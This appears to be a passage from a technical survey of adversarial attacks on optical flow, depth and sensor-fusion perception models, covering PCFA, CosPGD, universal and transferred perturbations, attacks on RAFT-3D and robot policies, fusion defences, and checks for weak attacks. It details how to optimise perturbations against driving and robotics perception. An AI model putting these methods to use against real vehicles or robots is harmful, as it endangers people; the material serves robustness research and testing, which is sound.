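A patch has to work at many positions and in many scenes, which limits how much harm it can do to any one pair of frames. Schmalfuss and colleagues wanted to measure the worst case instead. Their Perturbation-Constrained Flow Attack (PCFA) can change every pixel of both frames. It looks for perturbations δ₁ and δ₂ that solve this problem:

minimise L(f̌, fᵗ) subject to ‖(δ₁, δ₂)‖₂ ≤ ε√(2IC)

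Here f̌ is the attacked flow, fᵗ the target flow, I the number of pixels in a frame and C the number of colour channels. Pixel values in the perturbed frames must also stay between 0 and 1.

The first step is to choose a target flow field. Schmalfuss and colleagues mainly use zero motion everywhere and the reversed flow, −f, but any flow field can be the target.

The second step is to limit the L2 norm of the perturbation to ε times the square root of the number of colour values, which makes ε independent of image size. Setting ε = 0.005 limits the root-mean-square change to 0.5% of the colour range. Two colour frames of 1242 × 375 pixels, a typical KITTI size, contain about 2.8 million values, so the L2 norm may reach 0.005 × √2,794,500 ≈ 8.4. The attacker could spread this change evenly or concentrate it, for example by moving about 70 values from 0 to 1. An L∞ budget of 8/255 lets every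 value change by 0.031, so it allows a root-mean-square change about six times as large.

Third, the attack has to keep colours valid. Clipping does this by cutting off values outside the range after each step, but a clipped pixel can stop responding to the gradient. PCFA can instead optimise an unrestricted variable w and compute the perturbation from it:

δ = ½(tanh(w) + 1) − image

Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the perturbed frame's pixel values always lie between 0 and 1. Carlini and Wagner had used the same substitution to attack classifiers.

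Fourth, PCFA turns the bound into a penalty, so that an ordinary optimiser can handle it:

minimise L(f̌, fᵗ) + μ · max(0, ‖δ‖² − B²)

B is the largest norm allowed, and δ now stands for both perturbations together. Inside the bound, the penalty is zero and the attack optimizes only for the target flow. Outside it, the penalty grows very quickly because μ is large, often 500,000. As with Hasenbalg's penalty, the final perturbation can still exceed the bound.

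Finally, PCFA optimises the perturbation with 20 steps of L-BFGS, which uses recent gradients to estimate how the loss curves. This lets it adapt the direction and length of each step, whereas I-FGSM changes every pixel by the same fixed amount. One L-BFGS step can require several gradient computations, so attacks with the same number of steps can need different amounts of computation.

Schmalfuss and colleagues compared PCFA with I-FGSM on five networks. At every perturbation size they tried, PCFA brought the flow closer to zero than I-FGSM did. But I-FGSM worked under an L∞ bound, and they ran it for only ten steps, just enough to reach the edge of its budget, a practice they criticise. The comparison shows that PCFA beats I-FGSM as earlier flow research had used it, but not how PCFA compares with a longer, well-tuned PGD attack.

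### Why the cosine loss fails on zero motion

To choose a loss, Schmalfuss and colleagues attacked RAFT on KITTI with ε = 0.005 and a target of zero motion, then measured the average distance between the attacked flow and zero. The distance was 3.54 pixels with the endpoint error as the loss, 7.46 with the mean squared error (which gives most weight to the fastest-moving pixels), and 32.37 with the cosine loss.

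The last result means that the attack did nothing, since 32.37 pixels is the average length of RAFT's flow vectors on clean frames. A vector of length zero has no direction, so its angle to the attacked vector is undefined and the formula gives 0/0. Software usually prevents this by adding a tiny number to the denominator. The cosine is then 0 whatever the network predicts, so the gradient is also zero and the perturbation never changes from its starting point. A tester who combined this loss with this target would wrongly find the network perfectly robust.

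The cosine loss can also mislead in the other direction. When the target is the reversed flow, RAFT's prediction starts 2 × 32.37 = 64.7 pixels away from it. The endpoint-error loss reduced this distance to 18.8 pixels. The cosine loss increased it to 86.0, or to 129.4 with clipping, because it measures only the direction of the flow vectors and ignores their length.

### What a robustness score measures

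Schmalfuss and colleagues use two scores, both average endpoint errors. The first measures the strength of the attack as the distance from the attacked flow to the target, which is lower for stronger attacks. The second measures the robustness of the network as the distance from the attacked flow to the unattacked prediction, which is lower for more robust networks.

Comparing the attacked prediction with the unattacked one, rather than with the true flow, keeps robustness separate from accuracy. Suppose the true motion at a pixel is (10, 0), the network predicts (8, 0), and an attack changes this to (12, 0). The error is 2 pixels both before and after the attack, so a comparison with the true flow shows no effect, although the output moved by 4 pixels. Another reason not to use the true flow is that perturbing the frames may change the correct flow, and nobody knows what the new correct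 flow is.

Since a network that always predicts zero motion would get a perfect score, a tester needs the clean error beside it.

The robustness score also depends on the target and the scene. A completely successful zero-flow attack gives a score equal to the average length of f, which is 32.4 pixels for RAFT on KITTI but might be only 5 pixels in a slower video. The share of the motion that remains after the attack is more useful for comparing datasets. On KITTI, PCFA left 3.54 of 32.37 pixels, or 11%.

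A zero-flow score also isn't the worst case. For RAFT it was at most 32.4 + 3.5 = 35.9 pixels, because the attacked flow ended within 3.5 pixels of zero on average. The reversed-flow attack moved the output by at least 64.7 − 18.8 = 45.9 pixels. The cosine loss with clipping moved it by 81.4 pixels, more than the endpoint-error loss did with the same target. Schmalfuss and colleagues treat this as a failed attack because it missed its target, which is reasonable if the aim is to control the flow. For a tester who wants to know how far a small perturbation can move the output, it was the most damaging of these attacks. The same network under the same budget can score below 36 or above 80, depending on the attack.

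Zero motion is still a sensible target when the danger is a missed object, such as a cyclist crossing in front of a car. Estimates of wild motion everywhere are a different problem, which other software might flag as a fault. A test report should state the target and the average motion on clean inputs alongside the score.

### Universal perturbations

PCFA normally computes a new perturbation for every pair of frames, whereas an attacker can reuse a universal perturbation across pairs. The two groups reached different conclusions about universal perturbations. Schrodi and colleagues used I-FGSM with five steps and found that small universal perturbations hardly affected flow on KITTI, and that only clearly visible ones did serious damage. They concluded that flow networks are safe as long as an attacker has no access to the image stream.

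Schmalfuss and colleagues used PCFA to optimise universal perturbations on training frames, then applied them to test frames. With ε = 0.005, RAFT's output changed by 3.5 pixels on KITTI and by 8.4 pixels on Sintel, a set of scenes from an animated film.

The findings on KITTI are compatible. A shift of 3.5 pixels is about 11% of RAFT's average motion there, and it can't raise the EPE by more than 3.5 pixels. One group describes a small effect as robustness, while the other shows that it isn't zero. The Sintel result is harder to reconcile with a general claim of safety, and Schrodi and colleagues report universal attacks only for KITTI. Five steps of I-FGSM may also have been too weak to find the best perturbation.

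An attacker may not need access to the network under attack. On Sintel, a perturbation made for SpyNet moved RAFT's output by 6.8 pixels, and one made for FlowNet2 moved it by 7.8. The same kind of transfer was weaker on KITTI, where the shifts were 1.9 and 2.9 pixels. Perturbations made for RAFT on KITTI strongly affected GMA, which is derived from RAFT, but had less effect on older designs.

These transfer tests applied the same perturbation to both frames, as might happen if something were stuck to the lens. This restriction slightly strengthened universal attacks but usually weakened attacks on individual pairs of frames. For example, RAFT's remaining distance from zero rose from 3.8 to 5.4 pixels in the attacks on individual pairs.

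### CosPGD's weights

An attack can bring the average predicted flow close to a target while the model still predicts normal motion for some objects. *CosPGD* (Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper, 2023) reports this for an attack on RAFT using ordinary PGD and a zero-motion target. After 40 steps, parts of the original flow were still visible.

CosPGD, which DispBench applies to stereo networks, gives the most weight to pixels that the network still gets right. A targeted attack needs the opposite, so pixels that already match the target receive little weight:

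minimise Σᵢ (1 − cos(softmax(f̌ᵢ), softmax(fᵗᵢ))) · Lᵢ

The softmax function turns a list of numbers into positive values that add up to 1. For a classifier or a segmentation network, these values are the class probabilities, and cosine similarity is a natural measure of how well two sets of them agree. A flow vector has only two entries, horizontal and vertical motion, and applying softmax to them does not produce class probabilities.

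With a zero target, the weight depends on the difference between horizontal and vertical motion, not on the distance to the target. The target's shares are (0.5, 0.5). An attacked vector of (5, 5) has the same shares, so its weight is 0 and the pixel has no effect on the attack, although the vector is about 7 pixels from the target. The vectors (1, 0) and (4, 3) are 1 and 5 pixels from the target, but both have shares of about (0.73, 0.27) and a weight of 0.09.

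CosPGD nevertheless worked better than PGD in the experiments. With a budget of 8/255 and 40 steps on KITTI, it brought more of RAFT's flow vectors close to zero, and its largest remaining errors were smaller. On one version of Sintel, the average distance to the target fell to 1.55 pixels. The flaw may do little harm because few pixels move exactly diagonally. A tester who uses CosPGD on flow should still run an attack with the plain endpoint error and keep the stronger result for each pair of frames. Plotting the distance for every pixel also helps.

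### Are accurate networks easier to attack?

Schmalfuss and colleagues ranked five networks by accuracy and by their zero-flow score. RAFT and GMA were the most accurate and the least robust, SpyNet was the least accurate and the most robust, and FlowNet2 and PWC-Net lay in between. They interpreted this as evidence of a tradeoff between accuracy and robustness in flow networks.

Part of this pattern follows from the score. SpyNet may look robust because it predicts less motion, so the attack has less motion to erase. Schmalfuss and colleagues give the average clean motion only for RAFT, but their universal attacks allow a rough estimate for the other networks. RAFT's flow was 28.5 pixels from zero after one such attack, and a similar attack moved it by 3.5 pixels. The sum, 32.0, is close to the true average of 32.4. The table compares the same sum for the other networks with the distance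 from zero that remained after PCFA attacked each pair of frames separately.

| Network | Average clean motion | Left after PCFA | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpyNet | about 16 px | 4.5 px | 28% |
| PWC-Net | about 22 px | 4.3 px | 19% |
| FlowNet2 | about 24 px | 3.2 px | 14% |
| GMA | about 31 px | 3.6 px | 12% |
| RAFT | 32.4 px | 3.8 px | 12% |

SpyNet's score could hardly exceed 21 pixels, while RAFT's had to be at least 28. SpyNet would therefore have looked more robust even if the attack had erased all motion from both networks' estimates. When the scores are expressed as shares, the order stays the same but the differences shrink, and FlowNet2 is almost level with the two most accurate networks. On this measure, the evidence for a trade-off comes largely from SpyNet.

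Adversarial training gives more direct evidence that making a model more robust can reduce its accuracy. Schrodi and colleagues fine-tuned RAFT on frames that they attacked during training. This made it more robust, including against a version of I-FGSM with momentum that they hadn't used in training. They describe the loss of accuracy as small, which is fair for the smallest budget, 0.002, where the EPE on clean frames rose from 5.5 to 6.0 pixels. With a budget of 0.02, however, it nearly doubled to 10.2. Training with the smallest budget also gave little protection against attacks with the largest.

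*FlowBench* (Agnihotri, Caspary and colleagues, 2025) is the widest comparison so far. It tested 57 checkpoints on three datasets, with nine adversarial attacks and 23 common corruptions such as noise and blur. A checkpoint is a saved set of weights, so one design can appear several times. *FlowBench* found that the methods with the best results on standard benchmarks were unreliable and did not generalise well. This extends the concern about accurate networks beyond the five that Schmalfuss and colleagues ranked. The finding doesn't show that accuracy causes the weakness, because newer networks also differ from older ones in design, size and training data.

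In *On the Generalization of Optical Flow*, Bauer, Bruhn and Schmalfuss (2025) measured robustness to new data separately from accuracy. They tested 20 models on datasets the models had not been trained on, and compared each model's score with the score that the overall trend predicts from its accuracy on familiar data. The difference is the model's effective robustness, so a model that scores 63% when the trend predicts 60% has an effective robustness of 3 points. More accurate models generally did better on new datasets too, but recent models tended to fall short of the trend. Models that used several image scales and avoided attention, the main mechanism in transformers, did better than the trend predicted.

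Under PCFA attacks, the models' effective robustness showed no notable correlation with their adversarial robustness. This is compatible with the earlier trade-off between accuracy and robustness, because effective robustness excludes the part that accuracy explains. A model can be accurate, cope unusually well with new datasets and still fail under attack, so results on unfamiliar scenes can't replace an adversarial test. Robustness to corruptions such as noise and fog was only weakly related to effective robustness, so it also needs its own test.

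Benchmarks built from image corruptions can also miss failures specific to optical flow. *Towards Dependable Optical Flow* (2024) notes that FlowBench's protocol omits asymmetric frame pairs, in which the two frames have different disturbances. For example, a lamp that comes on between two frames, or water that splashes onto the lens, affects only the second. This directly disrupts the match between the frames, while a blur that affects both equally may leave it largely intact. A test with different disturbances in the two frames is therefore the closest natural comparison for an attack that perturbs each frame separately, as PCFA does.

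## Testing models that take depth or flow as input

A system that uses depth or flow can fail in the model that takes this data as input or in the earlier step that computes it from camera images, so a tester can attack the system in two ways. In a direct attack, the tester changes the depth or flow array and leaves the camera images alone. In an attack through the frames, the tester changes the camera images, recomputes depth or flow from them, and passes the result to the model.

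### Gradients through the flow estimator

A direct attack on a flow-based classifier is ordinary PGD with the flow array in place of the image. An attack through the frames uses the chain rule given earlier. If iₙ is frame n of the video, Xₙ the flow from frame n to frame n + 1 and C the classifier's loss, the gradient for any frame between the first and the last is

∂C/∂iₙ = (∂C/∂Xₙ₋₁)(∂Xₙ₋₁/∂iₙ) + (∂C/∂Xₙ)(∂Xₙ/∂iₙ)

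Suppose that slightly brightening one pixel in frame 5 raises a value in X₄ by 0.5 pixels of motion and lowers a value in X₅ by 0.4. If the loss changes by 0.3 per pixel of motion in the X₄ value and by −0.2 in the X₅ value, brightening the pixel raises the loss by about 0.3 × 0.5 + (−0.2) × (−0.4) = 0.23, so the attacker should brighten it.

The factors ∂X/∂i exist only if the flow estimator has usable derivatives, which the usual implementations of the classical algorithms TV-L1 and Farneback do not provide. Estimating a single gradient by changing one pixel value at a time would take about 2.5 million runs of the algorithm for 11 colour frames of 320 × 240 pixels. A differentiable substitute such as FlowNet 2.0 needs far less computation. Inkawhich and colleagues first fine-tuned their FlowNet 2.0 for six epochs to reproduce TV-L1's flow.

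The way a system stores flow can also block the gradient. Flow between −20 and 20 pixels, saved as an 8-bit greyscale image, has steps of about 0.16 pixels. Rounding to these steps has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, and clipping has a derivative of zero for any motion beyond 20 pixels. A tester who backpropagates through the rounding would find no gradient and might wrongly conclude that the model is robust. To avoid this, testers usually skip the rounding when computing the gradient and apply it when scoring the attack.

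### Three attacks on action recognition

Inkawhich and colleagues tested their attack on UCF-101, a set of 13,320 YouTube clips showing 101 activities such as archery and rowing. They compared three variants:

- The one-shot attack computes the gradient once and changes all 11 frames by ε in the direction of its sign, as FGSM does.
- The iterative-saliency attack also computes the gradient once, but changes one frame at a time and stops when the classifier errs. It starts with the frame that has the largest average gradient.
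- The refreshed version of the iterative attack computes a new gradient after each changed frame. It never changes the same frame twice.

The table shows the classifier's accuracy on 11-frame stacks. Guessing would give about 1%.

| Budget ε | One-shot | Iterative | Iterative, refreshed gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.0% | 74.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.005 | 25.7% | 25.3% | 3.8% |
| 0.015 | 23.6% | 22.1% | 0.8% |
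| 0.035 | 12.9% | 11.1% | 0.1% |

With the smallest budget, a little over one brightness level out of 255, a tester using the one-shot attack would find that the classifier still gets a quarter of the stacks right. Under the refreshed attack, it gets less than 4% right, even though that attack changes only about three frames on average when it succeeds. Accuracy under the one-shot attack also falls slowly as the budget grows sevenfold, which suggests that the old gradient is unreliable further from the original frames. Even the refreshed attack takes only one step per frame, so a full PGD attack on all the frames might succeed with an even smaller budget.

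Attacking whole videos gave nearly the same results. The refreshed version with the smallest budget still cut accuracy from 81.0% to 3.9%, even though the classifier averages its predictions over all the stacks in a video, which might have weakened the attack.

Only larger perturbations transferred to systems with classical flow algorithms. With a budget of 0.005, the one-shot attack lowered accuracy from 69.6% to 65.3% for TV-L1 and from 68.9% to 68.3% for Farneback. With 0.035, it lowered them to 29.8% and 28.0%. Small perturbations worked better on the TV-L1 system than on the Farneback one. Inkawhich and colleagues give no reason, but this may be an effect of the fine-tuning, because their substitute had learned from TV-L1 flow. The refreshed attack did slightly better at the largest budget, lowering accuracy to 23.8% and 25.1%, but it kept going until the target system made a mistake,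 so an attacker would have to see that system's decisions.

The classifier in these tests uses flow alone. In practice, it is usually half of a two-stream model, which also classifies the colour frames and combines the two predictions. Inkawhich and colleagues argue that fooling the flow stream compromises the whole model, but they didn't test the combined model. An attack that alters the frames would reach both streams, since the colour stream reads the same frames.

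### Three places to attack RAFT-3D

Hasenbalg used a single system to compare direct attacks with attacks through the images. RAFT-3D computes three-dimensional motion, or scene flow, from two successive left camera images and two disparity maps. A separate stereo network, GA-Net, computes each disparity map from a left and a right image. The attacker can therefore change the disparity maps, the left images after GA-Net has finished, or all four camera images before GA-Net runs.

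Every attack was designed to make the model estimate zero motion and ran for up to 400 steps on each of 200 KITTI scenes. A pixel counts as wrong if its flow or either of its two disparities is off by more than 3 pixels and more than 5%. The last column gives the average distance between the estimated scene flow and zero motion, so a low number means the attack reached its target.

| What the attacker changes | Wrong scene flow | Wrong optical flow | Wrong first disparity | Distance from zero motion |
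|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.3% | 1.2% | 0.5% | 7.47 |
| Disparity maps | 11.9% | 10.0% | 10.9% | 7.07 |
| Left images, after GA-Net | 82.9% | 82.8% | 0.5% | 0.88 |
| Left images and disparity maps | 85.0% | 81.1% | 61.0% | 1.27 |
| Nothing, smaller GA-Net | 4.1% | 3.0% | 1.9% | 7.50 |
| All four images, through smaller GA-Net | 87.8% | 83.4% | 84.4% | 0.38 |

Changing only the disparity maps had little effect on the estimated motion, even though the changes were about as large as those in an attack with no size limit. RAFT-3D copies the first disparity map straight to its output, so the 10.9% of wrong disparities in that row are the attacker's own edits, not errors by the network. The errors in optical flow are better evidence of how the network responds, and the images affect them far more than the disparity maps do.

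The image attack also made RAFT-3D's depth predictions less accurate. RAFT-3D uses its motion estimate to predict each point's disparity in the second frame, and the share of wrong predictions rose from 0.7% to 41.8% even though the attacker did not modify any disparity maps.

The attack through GA-Net is the most realistic of the three for someone who alters what the cameras record, because such an attacker can't change the left image for RAFT-3D and keep the old one for GA-Net. It also came closest to zero motion, with smaller changes to the left images than the attack after GA-Net needed. A tester who held the disparity maps fixed would have reported that depth stayed almost perfect under attack, when 84% of the disparities were wrong. The last two rows use a smaller version of GA-Net because the larger one didn't fit into memory during the attack, so the baseline for the final row is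 the 4.1% above it.

One result in the table looks like an optimisation failure. An attacker who can change both images and disparity maps can leave the disparity maps alone, so this attack should get at least as close to zero motion as the image-only attack. It ended further away, at 1.27 instead of 0.88, probably because the penalty on large disparity changes pulled the search away from better solutions. Comparing an attack with a more restricted version of itself is a quick way to check for this problem.

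Hasenbalg also found that RAFT-3D samples the disparity maps at one-eighth of their resolution and ignores the values in between. The optimiser therefore changed isolated pixels, which formed a regular pattern of dots. Averaging the change over the full map includes the many untouched pixels, so the perturbation looks much smaller than it is on the values the network uses. Testers should measure its size on those values.

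### One attacked input out of three

Many models combine depth or flow with other inputs, and developers might expect the untouched inputs to compensate for the attacked one. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, using models that each take three inputs. One model used colour frames, optical flow and sound to recognise actions in EPIC-Kitchens, a set of videos filmed by people wearing cameras. Another used colour images, a depth map made from lidar points and a depth map from a stereo network to detect road users on KITTI.

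In each test, they attacked one input directly with ten steps of PGD and left the other two unchanged. The L∞ budget was 8/256 for colour and flow in the kitchen videos, 0.8 for the sound spectrogram and 16/256 for every input on KITTI. The table gives the share of correctly recognised actions and the average precision for cars, a detection score that is higher when the model finds more of the cars with fewer false alarms. "Standard" is a model that joins the features of all three inputs before its final layers. The last two columns show a defence and a comparison model.

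| Attacked input | Standard, no attack | Standard, attacked | Odd-one-out defence, attacked | Model without that input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions: colour | 30.2% | 0.0% | 16.8% | 21.9% |
| Actions: flow | 30.2% | 0.0% | 22.1% | 23.8% |
| Actions: sound | 30.2% | 0.0% | 22.1% | 25.6% |
| Cars: colour | 93.5% | 14.3% | 85.1% | 90.4% |
| Cars: lidar depth | 93.5% | 1.6% | 87.8% | 93.2% |
| Cars: stereo depth | 93.5% | 3.6% | 89.8% | 92.8% |

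Attacking any one of the three inputs was enough to break the standard model. Average precision fell from 81.5% to between 4.6% and 11.1% for pedestrians, and from 87.7% to between 7.2% and 12.3% for cyclists. The last column shows the average precision possible with only the intact inputs. A model that had never received the lidar depth map would have scored 93.2% on cars, so the standard model would have scored far higher if it had ignored the attacked input.

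Averaging the predictions of three separate models failed in the same way, because one extreme score can outweigh the other two. Suppose the models with intact inputs each give the right class a score of 5 and a wrong class a score of 1. If the attacker alters the third input so that its model gives the right class 1 and the wrong class 20, the averages are 3.7 and 7.3, and the wrong class wins. In a majority vote, the right class would have won by two to one.

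The attacker doesn't need to know how the model combines its inputs. Yang and colleagues report in their *Supplementary Materials* that perturbations built against a single-input classifier still reduced the kitchen model's accuracy on actions to below 0.5%. However, that classifier shared its feature extractor with the kitchen model, so these attackers knew more than an outsider would.

### The odd-one-out defence

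The defence by Yang and colleagues tries to find the attacked input and leave it out. A small network compares the features of the k inputs and outputs k + 1 probabilities: one for each input being inconsistent with the others, and one for all of them being intact. The model also has k + 1 ways of combining features. Each of the first k leaves out a different input, and the last uses them all. The final features are the weighted sum

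z = Σⱼ oⱼ eⱼ

where oⱼ is the jth probability and eⱼ the result of the jth combination. If the network gives colour 0.02, flow 0.90, sound 0.03 and "all intact" 0.05, then 90% of the weight goes to the combination of colour and sound. The researchers trained the comparison network and the combining layers on attacked inputs, while the feature extractors stayed fixed.

The defended model lost little accuracy on unattacked data and recovered most of the accuracy lost to the attacks. The attacks were adaptive. As a control, the researchers replaced the comparison network's choices with random ones, and accuracy on attacked actions returned to zero. The benefit therefore comes from identifying the right input, not just from the extra layers or training.

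This works better when the inputs share more information. On KITTI, colour, lidar depth and stereo depth each gave at least 87% average precision for cars when used alone, and the comparison network identified the attacked input in 93% to 98% of cases. On the kitchen videos, action recognition was 19% accurate with flow alone, 12% with sound alone and 30% with all three inputs. There, the network identified the attacked input in only 73% to 89% of cases and correctly identified intact data in only 67%.

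The main weakness is the assumption that the attacker changes only one input. The kitchen model's flow comes from its colour frames, and the stereo depth on KITTI comes from the cameras. An attacker who alters the video can change colour and flow together, which leaves sound as the input that doesn't match the others. On KITTI, the lidar could be the mismatched input for the same reason. Yang and colleagues leave attacks on several inputs to future work, so their results don't show what the defence would do in these cases. Someone testing a similar model should attack the shared camera images as well as each array separately.

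### Is colour or depth easier to attack?

On KITTI, attacking either depth map damaged car detection more than attacking the colour image. The opposite was true for object recognition. Zheng and colleagues used 100 steps of PGD to attack a classifier that combines colour with depth. A small perturbation reduced accuracy to zero when applied to the colour image alone or to both inputs together. Perturbing only the depth input also reduced accuracy to zero, but required a larger perturbation.

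They explain this by comparing the layers inside the two halves of the network. The layers that process depth produce similar features, which they take as a sign that the network has learned a simpler, smoother function of depth. They call the link between this similarity and robustness a conjecture. A simpler explanation is that the classifier depends more on colour, so an attacker gains little by changing the depth input. On one of their two datasets, a model trained on colour alone reached 87% accuracy and one trained on depth alone only 40%, partly because a ball and an orange have nearly the same shape.

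The budgets are also hard to compare because the classifier's depth input encodes surface directions rather than distances. Therefore, neither this study nor the KITTI tests can show that one sensor is more fragile in general.

Tests with ordinary noise suggest that a model's sensitivity to depth errors depends on its task. *F2G-Pose* (2026) estimates the position and orientation of objects from colour and depth. Depth noise that grew with distance harmed it more than changes in exposure, white balance or lighting. This is plausible because a position in metres depends directly on depth, while many objects can be named from their colour and texture. But an attack uses the most harmful perturbation it can find rather than ordinary noise, so attacks on depth and colour could rank differently.

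Zheng and colleagues placed adversarial patches on the colour image only and compared their classifier, which also uses depth, with one that doesn't. The model with depth was slightly more accurate under attack, but its advantage shrank as the patches grew. They then added a defence that rejects an input if its combined features lie too far from the average for the predicted class. With this defence, accuracy fell more slowly under adaptive attacks, but it still reached zero when the attacker could make large enough changes to the whole image. Their score counts a rejected attack as a success for the defence, which makes sense for a system that can stop and ask for help but less so for a car in traffic.

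### One object for the camera and the lidar

The car-roof objects by Tu and colleagues, described earlier, appear consistently in the camera image and the lidar data. The researchers trace the lidar beams to find where they would hit the object. This tracing and the image rendering are differentiable, so the gradient of the detector's loss can pass back through the lidar points and the pixels to the object.

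The loss lowers the confidence of every detection box that overlaps the car carrying the object and raises the confidence of boxes where there is nothing. To find out which sensor is responsible, the researchers also blocked the gradient from one sensor at a time, so that the object's design exploited only the other.

They tested the objects in simulation on KITTI and on XENITH, a larger set of driving scenes from North American cities. An attack succeeded if it either hid a car the detector had previously found or created a false detection.

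| Detector | Object designed against | Success on KITTI | Success on XENITH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar only | Lidar | 33.2% | 32.6% |
| Camera and lidar | Nothing (random object) | 7.6% | 9.2% |
| Camera and lidar | Lidar | 10.1% | 15.3% |
| Camera and lidar | Camera | 28.4% | 49.6% |
| Camera and lidar | Both | 34.7% | 49.8% |

Adding a camera protected the detector well against objects designed to attack the lidar, which worked only a little better than random ones. But it also gave the attacker a second sensor to attack. An attacker who could choose the best attack succeeded about as often on KITTI as against the detector with lidar alone, and much more often on XENITH.

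Some of the false detections appeared far behind the object. The detector assigns image features to lidar points by projecting the points into the image, where a nearby object and a distant wall can be only a few pixels apart. Strong features from the object can then be assigned to points on the wall. Adversarial training, with an added step that cleans up image features, cut the attack's overall success rate on XENITH from 49.8% to 10.8%. The rate of hidden cars fell from 43.2% to 3.6%, but the rate of false detections fell only from 11.8% to 7.5%. Tu and colleagues attribute the smaller drop to the faulty matching of pixels and points, which adversarial training doesn't correct.

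### Does another sensor make a model more robust?

The best evidence that combining sensors helps comes from *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2020). The researchers built four versions of one object detector, one using camera images, one using lidar and two combining both. On unattacked scenes from Waymo's driving dataset, the combined versions had a mean average precision of 0.361 and 0.350, compared with 0.322 for the camera and 0.238 for the lidar. The combined versions also generally outperformed the single-sensor versions when the researchers attacked one sensor. The lidar attack moved each point in space by a limited distance in metres before computing the depth map, so the limit is easy to interpret.

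Under attacks on the full camera image, the version that merged colour and depth at the input was much more robust than the camera-only version. Part of that lead existed without an attack, but the attacks widened it.

This seems to contradict the finding by Yang and colleagues that a model with three inputs does little better than a model with one. The attack budgets may explain much of the difference. Yang and colleagues allowed changes of 16 brightness levels on KITTI, while Wang and colleagues looked at a range of budgets and found that all their models did very badly against the strongest full-image attacks. An intact second sensor can help against a weak attack and make no difference against a strong one, so a tester who uses a single budget could reach either conclusion.

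The two groups also disagree about when a model should combine its inputs. Wang and colleagues found early fusion, which merges the inputs before extracting features, more robust than late fusion, mainly under attacks on the full image. In preliminary tests, Yang and colleagues found early fusion notably less robust. Wang and colleagues stacked colour and depth values for the same pixel, while Yang and colleagues combined several video frames, or video with sound and text, so both results may be right for their own kind of input.

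Adversarial training on one sensor can make a detector less accurate and less robust. When Wang and colleagues trained the early-fusion detector on attacked camera images, its precision without an attack fell from 0.361 to 0.200. It also became less robust to lidar attacks, and often even to camera attacks. Training on attacks against both sensors helped a little. So did limiting the training attacks to the area around each car, which may be why Tu and colleagues lost so little accuracy when they trained with a single object on a roof.

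An extra sensor can also reduce accuracy without an attack. *Scalable Benchmarking and Robust Learning for Noise-Free Ego-Motion and 3D Reconstruction* tested GO-SLAM, which tracks a camera's path while mapping its surroundings. Adding depth made it more robust to corrupted colour images. But noise in the depth data raised its tracking error from 0.46 to 3.78 cm, which was worse than using no depth.

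On this evidence, redundant inputs can give a model enough information to resist an attack, but the model may not use it. In the kitchen and KITTI tests, the standard models still relied on the attacked input even though the untouched inputs were good enough to produce much better answers. Models need training or a design that lets them discount an inconsistent input, and the inputs have to come from sources that the attacker can't change together. A claim that a second sensor adds robustness should therefore come with results for an attack on each sensor alone, an attack on both, and a model without the attacked sensor.

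### Robot policies that read depth

Recent attacks on robot policies, which are models that turn sensor data directly into movements, work mainly through the camera image. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) attacked OpenVLA, a model that takes a camera image and a written instruction. Its patches succeeded every time when the attacker had access to the model. Without access, they succeeded in 86.0% of cases in simulation and 79.3% when printed. The robot also failed 23.5% of the time with no patch and 39.5% with an ordinary one, so the attack does not account for all of the failures.

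*Beyond the Patch* (2026) optimised the surface pattern of a three-dimensional object so that a robot with a camera on its wrist would reach for it instead of the intended target. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) used a RealSense D455 depth camera, but ran OpenVLA on the camera's colour images. A patch's success in such a test is little evidence of how a policy that also uses the depth map would respond. Xie and colleagues, however, used safety patches to show that adversarial changes to depth can influence a robot's grasping model.

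Attacks on the depth input can start from research on ordinary depth errors. *Why Does Sensor Depth Fail Learned Manipulation Policies?* (2026) gives a policy two arrays per camera, the depth values and a mask that marks missing measurements. It compares exact depth, a constant value, noisy depth without gaps, and noisy depth with gaps, which separates the effect of wrong values from that of missing ones. These effects differed in the GO-SLAM benchmark, where mapping systems that left missing pixels out of their calculations handled gaps well, but wrong values hurt every system.

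*Noise-Invariant Spatial Encoding for 3D Manipulation Policies under Depth Corruption* (2026) adds two more realistic errors: wrong depths along the edges of objects, and readings from the wrong surface, as can happen with glass. It applies the same errors to every policy's input. But its own policy was trained on noisy depth and the published policies it compares against were trained on clean depth, so a better score could come from the training data rather than the design.

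A tester could turn these into adversarial tests by letting an optimiser choose the errors instead of drawing them at random. Depth errors need a separate limit in metres for each camera, because the first of these policies scales wrist depth to 0–2 m and the other camera's depth to 0–10 m. The mask has only two values, so it needs a limit on the number of changed pixels. An attacker who can change the mask could mark an obstacle as missing data, or an empty reading as a real surface right in front of the lens.

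## Telling a robust model from a weak attack

An attack finds one harmful perturbation, which need not be the worst one. Let E*(ε) be the largest error that any perturbation within the budget ε can cause, and E(ε) the error that a tester's attack reaches. Then

E(ε) ≤ E*(ε)

A high E(ε) therefore proves that the model is fragile, but a low one can mean either that the model is robust or that the attack failed. For example, the attack that used the cosine loss with a zero-motion target failed completely, leaving RAFT's flow unchanged.

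Defences make such failures more common. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes defences that leave the attacker without a useful gradient, even though harmful perturbations still exist. Most of the checks below come from the paper's list of warning signs for this problem. The list is for classifiers, so it needs some changes for depth and flow.

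### Checks on an attack

The measured error should not fall as ε grows. Every perturbation allowed at 2/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so E*(ε) can only rise or stay level. If the measured error falls, the attack at the larger budget has failed to find a perturbation as damaging as the one found at the smaller budget. A tester can fix small drops by starting each attack from the result at the previous budget. *Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2024) reports the expected pattern for a classifier, whose accuracy fell from 43.65% at ε = 8/255 to 10.70% at 16/255, 0.49% at 32/255 and 0% at 64/255.

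This check needs several budgets. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) warns that a test at one fixed ε can confuse a failed attack with real robustness. Such a test can also exaggerate a real effect. *Targeted Adversarial Perturbations for Monocular Depth Prediction* tested blurring attacked photographs before giving them to Monodepth2. With a budget of 0.02 and a target 10% closer or farther, the attack came within less than 0.5% of its target without blurring and about 3% with it. At that budget alone, blurring looks like a sixfold improvement, but it only forced the attacker to use a perturbation ten times as large, because the attack without blurring already came within about 3% at a budget of 0.002.

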